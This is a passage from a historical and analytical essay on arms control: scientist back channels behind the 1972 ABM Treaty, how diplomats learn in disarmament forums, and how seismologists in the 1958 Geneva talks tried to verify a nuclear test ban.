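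The US government took up experts' ideas about arms control under President Kennedy in 1961. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who had attended an unofficial disarmament conference in Moscow a few weeks earlier, became the president's science adviser. Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, hired analysts from RAND. In September Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the subject a permanent office and staff.

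But having the right people in government did not settle the policy. In January 1967 President Johnson asked the current and former White House science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs whether a defence against a Soviet missile attack would work and whether he should build one. Herbert York, who was there, recalled that they all said no. In a speech that September, McNamara explained why such a defence would only speed up the arms race, then announced a smaller one against China. The military chiefs and many members of Congress wanted a system, and an election was coming.

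### How the argument reached Moscow

The Pugwash conferences are named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Participants attend as individuals, not as government representatives. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that the meetings and the quiet discussions around them sometimes served as a back channel through which governments could consider arms control ideas without committing themselves.

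Soviet participants were less independent than the format implied. In January 1960, according to party records cited in Matthew Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash suggested a meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements in the official test ban talks. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences then wrote to the party's Central Committee proposing to send a delegation, and the matter came before the party Secretariat on 23 February. Western scientists therefore couldn't assume that their Soviet colleagues were saying what they privately thought. But the same controls meant that these colleagues had some standing in Moscow and would probably report what they heard.

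Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Von Hippel relates that in conversations that year, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts that a missile defence would not stop a determined opponent and would set off a race between offence and defence. The Americans proposed a treaty. Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet academy, later helped persuade their government.

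There were also smaller channels. From 1964 Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, ran a bilateral study group with members of the Soviet academy. Jeremy Stone, later director of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for the treaty, according to von Hippel (2013). After many meetings, some of these people knew each other well. Time magazine described Millionshchikov on a hotel patio at the 1969 Pugwash conference in Sochi, lunging after a Frisbee thrown by Marshall Shulman, a Russia specialist from Columbia University.

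The Soviet government took longer to persuade than its scientists. When Johnson and McNamara put the argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he rejected it, saying that defences save lives and that offensive weapons should be limited instead. A year later, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko announced that Moscow was ready to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons. Official talks opened in November 1969, and the two sides soon nearly reversed their positions. Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty on missile defences alone, while the Americans insisted on limits on offensive missiles as well. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet negotiator, dates the compromise to May 1971, when the two governments agreed to concentrate on a permanent treaty on defences and to work out some restrictions on offensive weapons alongside it.

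The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. The treaty banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and set up a joint commission to deal with complaints. New early-warning radars had to be on the country's edge and face outwards, so that they could not easily guide a defence of the interior. In Adler's terms this was retention, because officials who had never read Schelling now had to follow rules that reflected his reasoning.

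In September 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report for the academy's leadership that credited Pugwash proposals with the ABM Treaty, the interim agreement on offensive missiles, the NPT, the 1963 test ban and two other treaties. He was a leading figure in Pugwash, so he had good reason to judge its influence generously. His claim is much more plausible for missile defence, where it is possible to trace who made the argument to whom, than for the agreement on offensive weapons.

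### Few doors or many

Scientists took their ideas to both Washington and Moscow, with very different results at different times. Evangelista attributed the difference to domestic structure, meaning how far a state concentrates power and how much freedom groups outside government have. *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Russian archives and interviews on both sides to trace Soviet policy on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to the early Yeltsin years. Evangelista concluded that foreign scientists and activists, with their Soviet partners, were at times crucial in steering Moscow towards moderate responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

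In a highly centralised state, a scientist without a patron at the top cannot influence policy, but one the leader listens to can bypass the ministries, and the rest of the state then has to follow. The career of Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist, fits this pattern well. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives a participants' account of it. Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet academy's space research institute, had already discussed arms control with senior American physicists from a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. When President Reagan announced a plan for space-based missile defences in 1983, Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which asked American scientists in an open letter whether they had changed their minds about such defences. Stone and von Hippel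 replied for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. Sagdeev led studies that advised Moscow against copying the American programme, since countermeasures would cost much less.

In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising member of the Soviet leadership, on a trip to Britain. Three months later Gorbachev led the country and Velikhov had become a close adviser. In 1987 Velikhov took American congressmen to see a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was far from any border and faced the wrong way under the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was designed for early warning and could not have directed missile defenses. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it still broke the treaty, and the government began to pull it down.

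The speed of decisions also differed. In May 1986 Velikhov obtained government approval in one weekend for a joint project with American seismologists near the Soviet test site. In the United States, advocates could easily get a hearing in Congress but had difficulty getting a law passed. The House of Representatives voted that August to halt all but the smallest nuclear tests if the Soviet Union did the same, but supporters needed another six years to get a moratorium through the Senate and signed.

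Evangelista found that Soviet scientists and activists achieved less after 1989, when they could campaign openly, which is the paradox in his title. Their opponents in the armed forces and the arms industry could now organise too, and a leader's approval no longer guaranteed action.

The later history of the ABM Treaty suggests that the contrast has limits. The treaty had thirty years of practice, a standing commission and a large body of American expert opinion behind it, but President George W. Bush withdrew the United States with six months' notice and no vote in Congress. An American president needs the Senate's consent to join a treaty but in practice can withdraw without it, so in Washington, too, experts had few ways to influence this decision.

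### Did the experts make a difference?

Perhaps governments choose the experts who suit them. Haas reported that his contributors disagreed about this. Some, drawing on organisation theory, expected leaders in a crisis to seek information and defer to whoever could credibly supply it. Others, drawing on political science, expected leaders to take only advice that served their existing goals or helped them build coalitions. Johnson's 1967 decision supports this more sceptical view. So does President Nixon's decision to abolish his science advisory committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed him on missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

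Haas argued that leaders sometimes do not know where their own political interest lies, and that once they hand a question to experts, the arrangement may outlast the crisis. In the United States, experts also influenced policy by putting pressure on the president from outside. Physicists who had lost the argument over missile defence in the White House took it to the Senate and to the suburbs near the planned missile sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, Nixon's version of the system. Because Nixon could not be sure of getting money for a full defence, he had more reason to negotiate one away, even though he had not chosen these experts and did not like their advice.

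The ABM Treaty may also have served Soviet interests so well that Soviet leaders needed no persuading. The missile defence they were building around Moscow was expensive and easy to overwhelm, and the United States was ahead in the radars and computers that a better one would need. McDonnell, who studied three earlier attempts at nuclear cooperation between the superpowers, found that cooperation works best when neither side expects the other to gain an advantage, when leaders look years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. The treaty meets these conditions fairly well. Neither country had built much missile defence, and the radars were enormous and took years to build in full view of satellites.

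Those who stress ideas reply that a government can want to avoid a costly race without knowing how. Moscow could have copied the American system, or relied entirely on more missiles. At Glassboro in June 1967, the Soviet Union already had an expensive defence and a richer rival, yet Kosygin turned the proposal down. But McNamara announced the American system three months later, so by the time Gromyko accepted talks in 1968, Moscow had heard the argument for longer and also had a new American system to fear. The dates fit both explanations. After 1972 Moscow kept the defence around its capital and went on building missiles that could threaten American silos, which fits Nye's view that it had accepted only part of the theory.

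Scholars have developed explanations based on ideas more fully than those based on material incentives. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), writing about the end of the Cold War, counted dozens of complex models of how ideas had influenced Moscow, but only a few bare accounts of its economic and other material incentives. An explanation based on ideas can look better than it is when nobody has developed the alternative properly. Kraft (2018), in a history of Pugwash, wrote that scholars still knew remarkably little about the impact of such groups. Many of the people who describe the groups' influence also took part in them. Herbert Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, found the case for the scientists' and physicians' influence powerful, but Abrams had helped to found one of the physicians' groups that Evangelista credits.

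Another problem is that the American strategists disagreed with each other. Albert Wohlstetter, RAND's best-known analyst of surprise attack, defended Safeguard before Congress in 1969, while Wiesner and others from MIT attacked it. Donald Brennan, who had edited the 1960 *Daedalus* issue, also came to favour missile defence, and popularised the acronym MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", to mock the policy of leaving cities exposed. By Haas's definition, members of an epistemic community share beliefs about cause and effect, but these strategists did not share such beliefs about missile defence, the best-known case of their influence.

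Adler accepts that the community was really several factions, and takes this as evidence that a community needs little unity. The factions all rejected both the hope of abolishing nuclear weapons soon and the hope of winning a nuclear war, and they thought enemies could usefully cooperate. Adler's argument seems right about the general idea of arms control, which even Safeguard's defenders accepted. It works less well for the treaty itself, where one faction beat another, and by Haas's own account politics usually decides between experts who disagree. The most defensible claim is that the scientists proposed a workable treaty several years before either government wanted it, and that cost, fear and the Senate were much of the reason the governments later agreed to it. How much agreement a group needs also matters for AI researchers. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate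 Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call for them to take a leading role in research on limiting military AI.

### Who still talks to whom

American and Russian experts are still in contact, but their ties have weakened. Chatham House, a research institute in London, reported in 2026 that visa restrictions and sanctions on think-tanks and individual experts had made exchanging information far more difficult. Moscow's sanctions on foreign institutes also make it harder for Russians to talk to their peers. Much of the Russian debate has moved from arms control to how to strengthen deterrence and when a limited use of nuclear weapons might make sense. In Washington, layoffs and restructuring at the State Department have reduced the government's capacity to negotiate, so people outside government now hold much of the American expertise on inspections and data exchanges. Chatham House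 recommends unofficial talks between experts, known as "track 2", partly so that people with this expertise can teach their successors.

There may be little time left to learn from the scientists who took part. Velikhov died in December 2024, and Richard Garwin, one of the American physicists in the academy talks of the 1980s, died in May 2025. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran published their account in July 2026, hoping that younger physicists would look for similar opportunities. *Science and Global Security*, the journal that American and Soviet scientists founded in 1989, is still published.

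Chatham House writes that American and Chinese officials and experts have no history of close, direct engagement on arms control to draw on. This is largely true of officials. The two governments held a round of arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. The claim seems too strong for experts, given the decades of unofficial dialogue that Wu describes. The US academy's committee began meeting Chinese scientists in 1988. But these meetings show no sign of a Chinese Velikhov, someone who hears the foreign argument and can put it to the leader. Chatham House finds that Chinese officials tend to answer requests for talks by pointing to their promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It sees more hope in the closed meetings of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, which China helped to revive in 2019.

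Most of the experts Chatham House consulted thought Washington and Moscow would probably need a crisis before returning to arms control, much as Haas would have predicted. A crisis can make leaders ask for advice, but it does not give anyone practical experience of arms control, and American and Russian inspectors last visited each other's missile bases under New START in March 2020.

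## How do diplomats acquire knowledge in a forum and pass it on?

The diplomats who speak for most states in Geneva, Vienna and New York spend far less time on arms control than Velikhov, Garwin and their colleagues, who worked on it for decades. Foreign ministries usually move diplomats after three or four years, often to a different subject. Flávio Soares Damico, for example, recalled in a speech reprinted in RSIS's *Navigating Uncertainty* (2025) that he was Brazil's ambassador in Singapore from May 2016 to December 2019. By 2022 he was chairing the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

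Some events in these forums recur less often than diplomats change posts. NPT review conferences are five years apart, so many diplomats attend only one and some attend none. In the Conference on Disarmament (CD), six states hold the presidency each year, so each of the 65 members gets a turn about once in eleven years. By then, the diplomats who handled that country's last presidency have almost certainly left. A delegation therefore depends on institutional memory, the knowledge that stays in an organisation after the people who acquired it have gone.

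### A first posting

A diplomat from a small country who has spent her career on trade may arrive in Geneva after her predecessor has left. She can learn the job in several ways, which differ a good deal in what knowledge will reach her successor.

| Way of learning | What it mostly teaches | What remains when she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Files and agreed language | Facts, procedure, past positions | The texts, usually without the reasons for them |
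| Working papers | Facts, and what the sponsors want | The paper itself, in the forum's records |
| Informal consultations | Other states' limits | Nothing, unless she writes a note |
| A chair's drafts | Drafting, and other states' limits | The versions, often without the objectors' names |
| Coalitions | Procedure, and what allies know | The group's positions and its other members |
| Briefings and visits | Technical facts | Slides, and contacts who may move too |
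| Formal courses | Facts and procedure | Course materials and a network of former participants |

A diplomat can easily find the basic documents, even if her mission keeps poor files. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) compiled a briefing book that includes the agenda and draft rules of procedure for the 2026 NPT conference. Agreed language takes longer to learn. Before she proposes a sentence, she looks through earlier final documents for a phrase she can reuse. If a familiar phrase is missing from a new text, some delegation has probably objected to it, and she can ask around to find out which.

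A phrase can also matter more than its drafters expected. In 2010 the NPT parties agreed to mention the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Céline Nahory, a campaigner writing in a UNODA collection (2017), dates the momentum of the Humanitarian Initiative, a movement of governments and campaigners, to those words. Three conferences on the subject followed in 2013 and 2014, and then a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017. The nuclear powers boycotted the treaty, although they had accepted the phrase. A new diplomat who knows this history will understand why a delegation might spend hours negotiating a single word.

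Files seldom record why a government gave way, so a diplomat has to learn that from people who were there. Cortino (2025), in *Negotiating Stability*, describes an American programme in which 20 younger experts studied past treaties with the help of those who had negotiated them. His team studied the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and had no verification. The team learned from interviews that the treaty was something of a consolation prize for Russia after the United States left the ABM Treaty. Veterans can also pass on mistakes. A senior official told the group that the Chinese word for "risk" combines "danger" and "opportunity", a version of an old saying about the word for "crisis" that linguists have been correcting for years.

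### Learning in the meetings

Working papers are written proposals or analyses that states submit to a conference. A diplomat has to learn the subject to draft one, and by looking for co-sponsors she finds out which states agree with her government and how far. Working papers also suit small missions, because one person can write a paper that 190 governments may read.

A diplomat learns most about other states' limits in private. A delegate who has listed five objections in the plenary may admit over coffee that only one of them matters. Refusals can be informative too. Damico told his audience in Singapore that military powers with no interest in compromise still like to keep arms control talks going, and that the talks give early warning of how far those powers trust each other. He thinks a state that won't commit itself often just wants to keep its options open. A diplomat who hears such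 things every week will know a great deal by the end of her posting that is almost entirely missing from the official record.

Delegates can learn some of these limits from a chair's drafts. A delegate who compared Do Hung Viet's four drafts at the 2026 NPT conference could see which sentences had been weakened and infer who had insisted on the changes.

Chairs also have to learn their job, usually after their predecessors have moved on. In March 2026, Do, who was to chair the 2026 NPT Review Conference, and other conference officers met some of their predecessors in Annecy, France. According to VCDNP's *Seeking Solutions for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), they spent half a day on how to manage a conference and negotiate its final document. The conference failed to agree on a final document, but nobody knows how it would have gone without the advice.

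Continuity is harder still in the CD. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* criticizes the CD for changing presidents too often and having to renew its mandates every year. *Revitalizing the Conference on Disarmament* (Dalaqua and Zhang, 2023) reports that a 2023 workshop discussed the length of presidencies and the idea of a permanent bureau. The workshop also discussed the existing arrangement under which the year's six presidents consult the last president of the previous year and the first of the next.

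Coalitions help a new diplomat most in her first year. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, and the European Union both hold their own meetings during NPT conferences, where a delegate with no nuclear expertise can ask a colleague who has some. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also briefed the UN's regional groups before the 2026 conference. Much of a diplomat's socialisation also takes place in coalitions, as she picks up the group's habits and its sense of what is acceptable to say. Johnston saw this happen to Chinese diplomats when they first came to Geneva. Socialisation makes her effective quickly, but she may defend the group's position long before she asks whether it suits her own country.

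Diplomats learn about the weapons themselves mainly through technical briefings and visits. VCDNP's *Multilateral Nuclear Diplomacy in Turbulent Times* (2024) describes a two-day workshop for 55 ambassadors, senior diplomats and experts in Krems, Austria. Speakers explained that AI in nuclear weapons systems might leave less time for decisions and make human operators less ready to intervene, but that AI might also make the monitoring of civilian nuclear plants more accurate. An ambassador can learn this in an hour, but the knowledge is lost when she leaves her post unless she has reported it to her ministry.

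### One delegate and six meetings

An NPT review conference has three main committees and three subsidiary bodies, and their meetings often overlap. In *Variation in delegation size in multilateral diplomacy*, Onderco (2019) used the official lists to show that the median delegation between 1975 and 2015 had two to four members, depending on the year. The largest delegation, sent by the United States in 1995, had 58.

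Onderco also found that, allowing for wealth and type of government, states with nuclear power stations sent delegations 69 per cent larger than states with no nuclear programme. The five recognised nuclear powers sent delegations more than five times as large. Richer states also sent more people. So the governments that already know most about nuclear technology also have the most people attending to learn about other states.

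His example of a small delegation's disadvantage is Venezuela in 1995, when the parties to the NPT had to decide how long to extend it. Venezuela was the first to propose a limited term and was prominent in the Non-Aligned Movement, but its three delegates could never lobby properly for the idea. Western governments and Russia were campaigning for an indefinite extension, so a larger Venezuelan team might well have lost too.

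The pattern extends beyond nuclear talks. Hugo and Egeland (2020), in *Patterns of participation in multilateral disarmament forums*, examined the participant lists of 24 meetings held between 2015 and 2018, on subjects from nuclear weapons to landmines. States with economies above $500 billion registered for 21 of the 24 on average, and states with economies below $5 billion for six or seven. Some of the smallest states had not joined all the treaties, but the gap remained when the researchers allowed for that. Russia sent nearly 25 people to each meeting it attended, while about one delegation in ten had only one member. At a conference in Dubrovnik, far from most countries' permanent missions, 39 of the 92 states sent just one person. Iceland, which is rich but small, averaged fewer than two delegates, so the size of a foreign service seems to matter as well as income.

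A state on the list of participants may not speak. *State participation at the UN nuclear talks*, by the British campaigning organisation Article 36, counted the countries that spoke in a UN working group on nuclear disarmament in 2016. Forty per cent of high-income countries spoke, compared with 15 per cent of low-income countries.

Small missions also find it harder to retain knowledge. In a delegation of 30, junior members can watch experienced ones, and 29 people remain when one leaves, whereas a lone delegate has nobody to learn from or hand over to. She probably covers several other subjects in Geneva too, as UNIDIR's *Building diplomatic capacity in disarmament and global security* points out, so she may have one day a week for disarmament.

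Onderco thinks that weak representation helped push states towards the 2017 ban treaty. States that stayed out of those negotiations had sent three or four more diplomats to each NPT conference since 1995 than states that took part. But the states that stayed out included all the nuclear powers and most of their allies, which send large delegations and had their own reasons to oppose a ban, so the same gap would have appeared even if no state had felt left out. He also found that states with large delegations did not go on to obtain more technical aid from the IAEA.

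### The courses

Formal training is partly meant to make up for these differences. The oldest programme is the UN disarmament fellowship, which Nigeria proposed and which began in 1979. According to UNODA's *Disarmament Fellowship*, it has trained more than 1,170 officials from 173 states. That is an average of about seven per state in 47 years, or roughly one new fellow every seven years.

UNODA's *Guidelines 2026 United Nations Fellowship Programme* (2025) describes a programme with up to 25 places, for which each government could nominate one candidate, preferably aged between 25 and 40. From February to October, fellows take at least eight online courses, visit UN offices and other institutions, and do research under a mentor. The UN pays for flights and a daily allowance, while governments keep paying the fellows' salaries. UNODA expects fellows to stay in the field for at least two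 years afterwards, but a ministry may ignore this if it needs them elsewhere, such as in its trade department.

The 2023 fellows visited the IAEA's laboratory for safeguards equipment, a monitoring station for the test ban, the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and a Brazilian plant that makes reactor fuel, according to the United Nations (2024). In Japan they talked with a survivor of the atomic bombings. In New York they practised negotiating by drafting a mandate for the group of experts on autonomous weapons. The 2024 fellows negotiated parts of a mock treaty protecting states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack. Their visit to Geneva was shorter than usual because the UN was short of money.

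Newcomers to Geneva can also take a two-week orientation course that UNIDIR and UNODA run each September. It covers the CD, outer space, biological and conventional weapons, cyber security and military AI. In 2025, 47 diplomats and officials took part, and UNIDIR says nearly 250 diplomats from more than 100 states have taken the course since 2019. UNIDIR also runs a fellowship on AI for women diplomats, which had 33 participants in 2025.

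The VCDNP offers a five-day course in Vienna. The 31st, in March 2026, trained 22 diplomats from 20 countries (VCDNP, *Spring 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Short Course*, 2026). They studied the NPT, the history of arms control, safeguards and real cases of nuclear verification, and former participants gave them tips on negotiating in Vienna. Many of the 22 were due to represent their governments at the NPT conference, which opened five weeks later.

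### Does training change how diplomats negotiate?

The organisers' evidence consists mainly of attendance figures and the opinions of people who attended. One of the diplomats in Vienna called the course the "best work-related training I've done in my 15-year diplomatic career". UNIDIR's *Effective, inclusive participation can offer a path out of paralysis* (2024) quotes a Japanese diplomat who found the explanations of the various fields helpful. UNODA published a volume of former fellows' reflections for the fellowship's anniversary. The praise is presumably sincere, and a diplomat who feels less lost may well speak up more, but none of this evidence covers what attendees did at the next conference.

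UNODA's *United Nations Programme of Fellowships on Disarmament at 40* (2020) notes that many former fellows now hold positions of responsibility. However, governments nominate the candidates, and they are likely to pick people they already expect to do well.

William Potter, who directs the centre in Monterey, writes in the same UNODA collection as Nahory that he has had students play negotiators for over forty years, often for a whole semester. Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet arms control negotiator who taught at his country's diplomatic academy, told Potter that he could lecture forever and his bright students would still have no real idea of what awaited them in their first posts. The two men then taught a two-week exercise in Bonn to American, Soviet and German students. Potter finds his students hard to distinguish from real negotiators by the end of a simulation, though he admits that how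 this happens "remains mysterious" to him.

Israelyan's opinion is some evidence, because he had experience of both the classroom and real negotiations. But it concerns skill in a simulation, and Potter is judging his own students.

A researcher could learn more fairly easily by matching the UN's published names of each year's fellows with the participant lists that most conferences publish. This would show whether former fellows speak more often, submit more papers or stay in the field longer than candidates whom their governments nominated but UNODA turned down. UNODA's first survey of alumni going back to 1979, planned for 2024, would also help.

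Even well-trained diplomats negotiate under instructions that they usually can't change. Damico described each government as bargaining at home as well as abroad, and argued that arms industries, which know exactly what a treaty would cost them, tend to win the argument at home. Training can help a delegate defend her instructions more skilfully and tell her ministry when they are hopeless.

Before the 2017 negotiations on the ban treaty, survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki met the Dutch foreign minister and members of parliament. Nahory believes that these meetings contributed to the Netherlands' decision to take part. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to do so, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. If she is right, the meetings helped persuade the Dutch to participate but did not change their view of NATO's nuclear deterrent.

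### Knowing the words and not the weapons

A diplomat can become fluent in agreed language while knowing very little about nuclear weapons. She can insist on the phrase "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" without knowing how much of a city one warhead would burn, or how many minutes a missile crew has to act on an order. Her colleagues may never notice, because they judge her by whether she knows the texts. Some training may even encourage this, since a simulated negotiation usually ends when the students agree on wording, whether or not it would restrain anyone.

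Negotiators don't need to be physicists if they can ask specialists what a proposed wording would mean in practice. Their job is to find words that many governments can accept. Russian and American delegations have room for specialists, but a single delegate from a small mission can look up the agreed language in her files and has nobody to ask about the warheads.

The problem grows when the technology is new. RSIS reports that a panel at the Singapore conference where Damico spoke drew on the history of nuclear arms control and concluded that diplomats and policymakers needed to understand disruptive technologies better. A newcomer to nuclear diplomacy can at least reuse phrases that better-informed people once argued over, but for a new weapon she has fewer such phrases and may borrow old ones that don't fit.

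The Humanitarian Initiative tried to bring facts back into the discussion. Its supporters gathered evidence on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, food supplies and the climate, and concluded that no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency. Nahory, who helped to steer the campaign, describes this as mass education of governments. It did give delegates from countries without nuclear programmes something of their own to say. But the initiative's central phrase has since become agreed language too, and delegates can repeat it without having read any of the evidence.

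In 2002 a UN group of experts recommended that disarmament courses teach people "how to think" about security, not "what to think". Potter says this principle allowed the group's very different members to agree. Governments endorsed the group's recommendations, but in 2016 only six reported on what they had done to implement them. Governments can also keep the same technical experts in a negotiation for many years while the diplomats come and go, as several did with their seismologists in the talks on a test ban.

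## How did seismologists prepare the verification of a nuclear test ban?

The Group of Scientific Experts worked from 1976 to 1996, reporting to the Conference on Disarmament (CD) and its predecessor in Geneva. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian seismologist, was its scientific secretary throughout. The group designed and tested a worldwide system for detecting underground nuclear explosions, and much of that system is now part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An earlier group of experts had tried to do the same job in seven weeks in the summer of 1958, but their agreement began to break down within five months.

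### The experts' conference of 1958

A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris, and a test at sea sends sound waves through the water. A test deep underground may release no debris, and the only sign of it at a distance is a tremor, which an earthquake can also cause. On 1 July 1958, experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban. They had by far the most trouble with underground tests.

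They had very little data, because only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had taken place, an American test called Rainier in Nevada the previous September. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected the tremor only up to 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan recording contains many other signals of about the same size from the same 24 hours.

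The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of the meeting. President Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Moscow took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the experts would fill in the details, but Washington meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the US State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

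The experts accepted only the direction of the ground's first movement as a way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. Western experts noted that a government running its own stations could reverse the reading by switching a few wires.

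The delegations proposed different networks. The Soviet Union wanted 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the air, and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events down to 1 kiloton. Sir William Penney, who headed the British delegation, suggested a compromise of ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts, each post with about ten seismometers. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave the total as 170 to 180, which presumably includes the ships. Penney's network would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and the conference recommended a system based on it.

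### How many earthquakes look like bombs?

The other 10 per cent would remain suspicious, and inspectors might have to visit the site. Soviet experts put the number of such events at 20 a year and the Americans at 100, which imply worldwide totals of 200 and 1,000 earthquakes of that strength a year. The experts therefore agreed on how well the network would work but differed by a factor of five on how many earthquakes it would have to deal with.

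This mattered because the Soviet Union was a closed country and regarded inspectors as likely spies. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* said that unidentified tremors might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year. The Western delegations wanted every unidentified event inspected, but the Soviet delegation wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. Western governments, which feared cheating, therefore had reason to prefer a high estimate of the number of earthquakes, while the Soviet government had reason to prefer a low one.

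In October 1958 the United States carried out another series of underground tests, Hardtack II, two of which gave useful recordings. After studying them, American seismologists lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each whole step down the magnitude scale, so a drop of 0.19 means about one and a half times (10^0.19) as many earthquakes at least as strong as the explosion. The seismologists also concluded that a first movement had to be three times as strong as the background noise to be reliable, instead of twice as strong, so the network would identify fewer earthquakes.

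On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin that the network would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then gave Congress a new estimate that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Visiting the site of every such earthquake in those two countries would have meant two to ten inspections a week.

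The Soviet delegation at first refused to consider the data because the Americans had not used the seismometers that the conference had specified. It later made the better objection that the Americans had included readings from the "shadow zone" in their averages. In this zone, between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, the structure of the Earth weakens the waves, so the readings made the explosions look smaller. Meanwhile, Albert Latter of RAND had worked out that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped to present the theory in Geneva, recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole".

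Romney's estimate turned out to be far too high. Richards and Zavales write that it was apparent by the early 1970s that the number for the Soviet Union and China was approximately zero. One reason is that seismologists had found a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions. An earthquake and an explosion can produce equally strong fast waves through the Earth's interior, but the explosion produces much weaker slow waves along the surface. In data from Nevada, the difference in surface waves was more than sixfold. Seismologists were only beginning to publish such results in 1963, too late to affect the talks.

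Another reason is that the Americans had misjudged how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. In 1960 they proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and assumed that magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons were related by *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*. By this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave different formulas.

| Formula | Where it comes from | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
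|---|---|---|
| *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | American assumption around 1960 | 19 kilotons |
| *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | Nevada, published in 1981 | about 10 kilotons |
| *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | Main Soviet test site, published in 1992 | 2.5 kilotons |

The proposed limit would therefore have been much stricter on the Soviet Union than the Americans who proposed it realised. An early hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported a tremor as strong as 5 kilotons would cause under Rainier's conditions. Latter rejected the report because it came without details: "I personally do not accept the Russian statement." By Levy's definition, American officials had learned from the 1958 tests, but much of what they learned was wrong, and distrust made it harder to correct.

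The two governments bargained over inspections until 1963. The United States lowered its demand from 20 a year on Soviet territory to between eight and ten, and the Soviet Union offered two or three, leaving a gap of five to eight. By then better records had reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which perhaps 10 to 15 would be hard to identify. But the Soviet government still feared espionage, and a comprehensive ban probably lacked the votes in the US Senate anyway. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests and had no verification provisions.

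Richards and Zavales attribute the trouble to governments asking technical experts whether a monitoring system was good enough. Experts can estimate how many explosions a network would miss, but how many misses are acceptable is a political decision.

The dispute did at least lead to much more funding for research. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million from the government, and the money came. One of the panel's proposals was to give each control post 100 seismometers instead of ten. When analysts add recordings from many instruments, the signal builds up while the random noise partly cancels. If the noise at each instrument were independent, ten times as many instruments would make the signal √10, or about 3.2, times clearer. The panel more cautiously expected an improvement of between 1.5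 and 2.5 times, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*.

Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. They add that Penney's network, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better.

### A standing group

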